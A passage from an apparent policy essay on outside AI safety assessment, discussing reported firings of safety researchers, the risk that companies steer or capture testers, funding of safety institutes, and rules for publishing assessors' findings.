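Outside assessors also depend on employees who feel able to speak to them. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

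ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not describe what they had done. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing materials outside the company.

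The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an assessor can still share information that the company has good reason to protect. OpenAI may also have applied a legitimate rule more harshly because the researchers were inconvenient. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, which could happen whichever side is right. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, the cautious ones will say less to assessors.

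The formal procedures that OpenAI announced five weeks later could help with this problem or make it worse. Approval to speak to an assessor gives an employee some protection against a later accusation of leaking. But it also means the company knows who is talking, which may discourage the employees with the most worrying things to report.

### Whether testers could drift toward the company's view

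A tester who needs a company's permission for the next assessment has a reason to avoid offending the company. Working in the same office as its staff for months may also expose the tester to the social pressures that Kwak described among bank supervisors.

Standards could also weaken through a company's choice of testers, even if no tester changed her mind. Suppose a company picks one of ten qualified testers for each borderline case, and five of them would object in 30% of cases and the other five in 10%. If it chose at random, it would face objections in 20% of cases. If it gradually stopped inviting the five stricter testers, the rate would fall to 10%, though each remaining tester could truthfully say that nobody had influenced her work.

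There is little sign so far that this has happened. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its July models, although it depended on Anthropic for the evidence. Transluce openly denied that it had employee-like access before its pilot began. These examples are encouraging, but they come from organizations that companies chose to admit. Outsiders would struggle to learn about a tester that a company never invited or a finding that an assessor softened before publication.

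Because the British institute is publicly funded, it does not need fees from OpenAI, which offers to pay all its outside assessors. Some decline, and OpenAI says payment never depends on results. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) observed that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers and depended on a close relationship with the leading companies to do their work. Critics worried that this could weaken oversight or make governments less willing to regulate. Araujo and colleagues suggested that institutes stay transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, though they thought that combining technical expertise with regulatory power could also produce better rules.

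A legal right to test models before release would address testers' dependence on access more directly, because a company could not exclude a tester for being strict. If a public body also chose the testers and paid them from a fee on all the leading developers, companies would have much less influence over who got the work. Regulators could then require a company to act on an outside finding even if its own tests gave a different result, much as the banking output floor limits what a bank can gain from its own models. Cooling-off periods would probably help less, since the evidence from finance on people who change sides is mixed.

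Rules about publication would still be necessary. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable when a finding would help an attacker, but a long delay could let a company release a model before anyone outside hears of the problem. A fixed deadline would limit this risk, as would a rule that assessors send urgent findings to a regulator immediately. Practitioners would remain closely involved, because the company would still need to help outsiders set up the model and understand its safeguards, but they would not control who ran the test or what the public learned.
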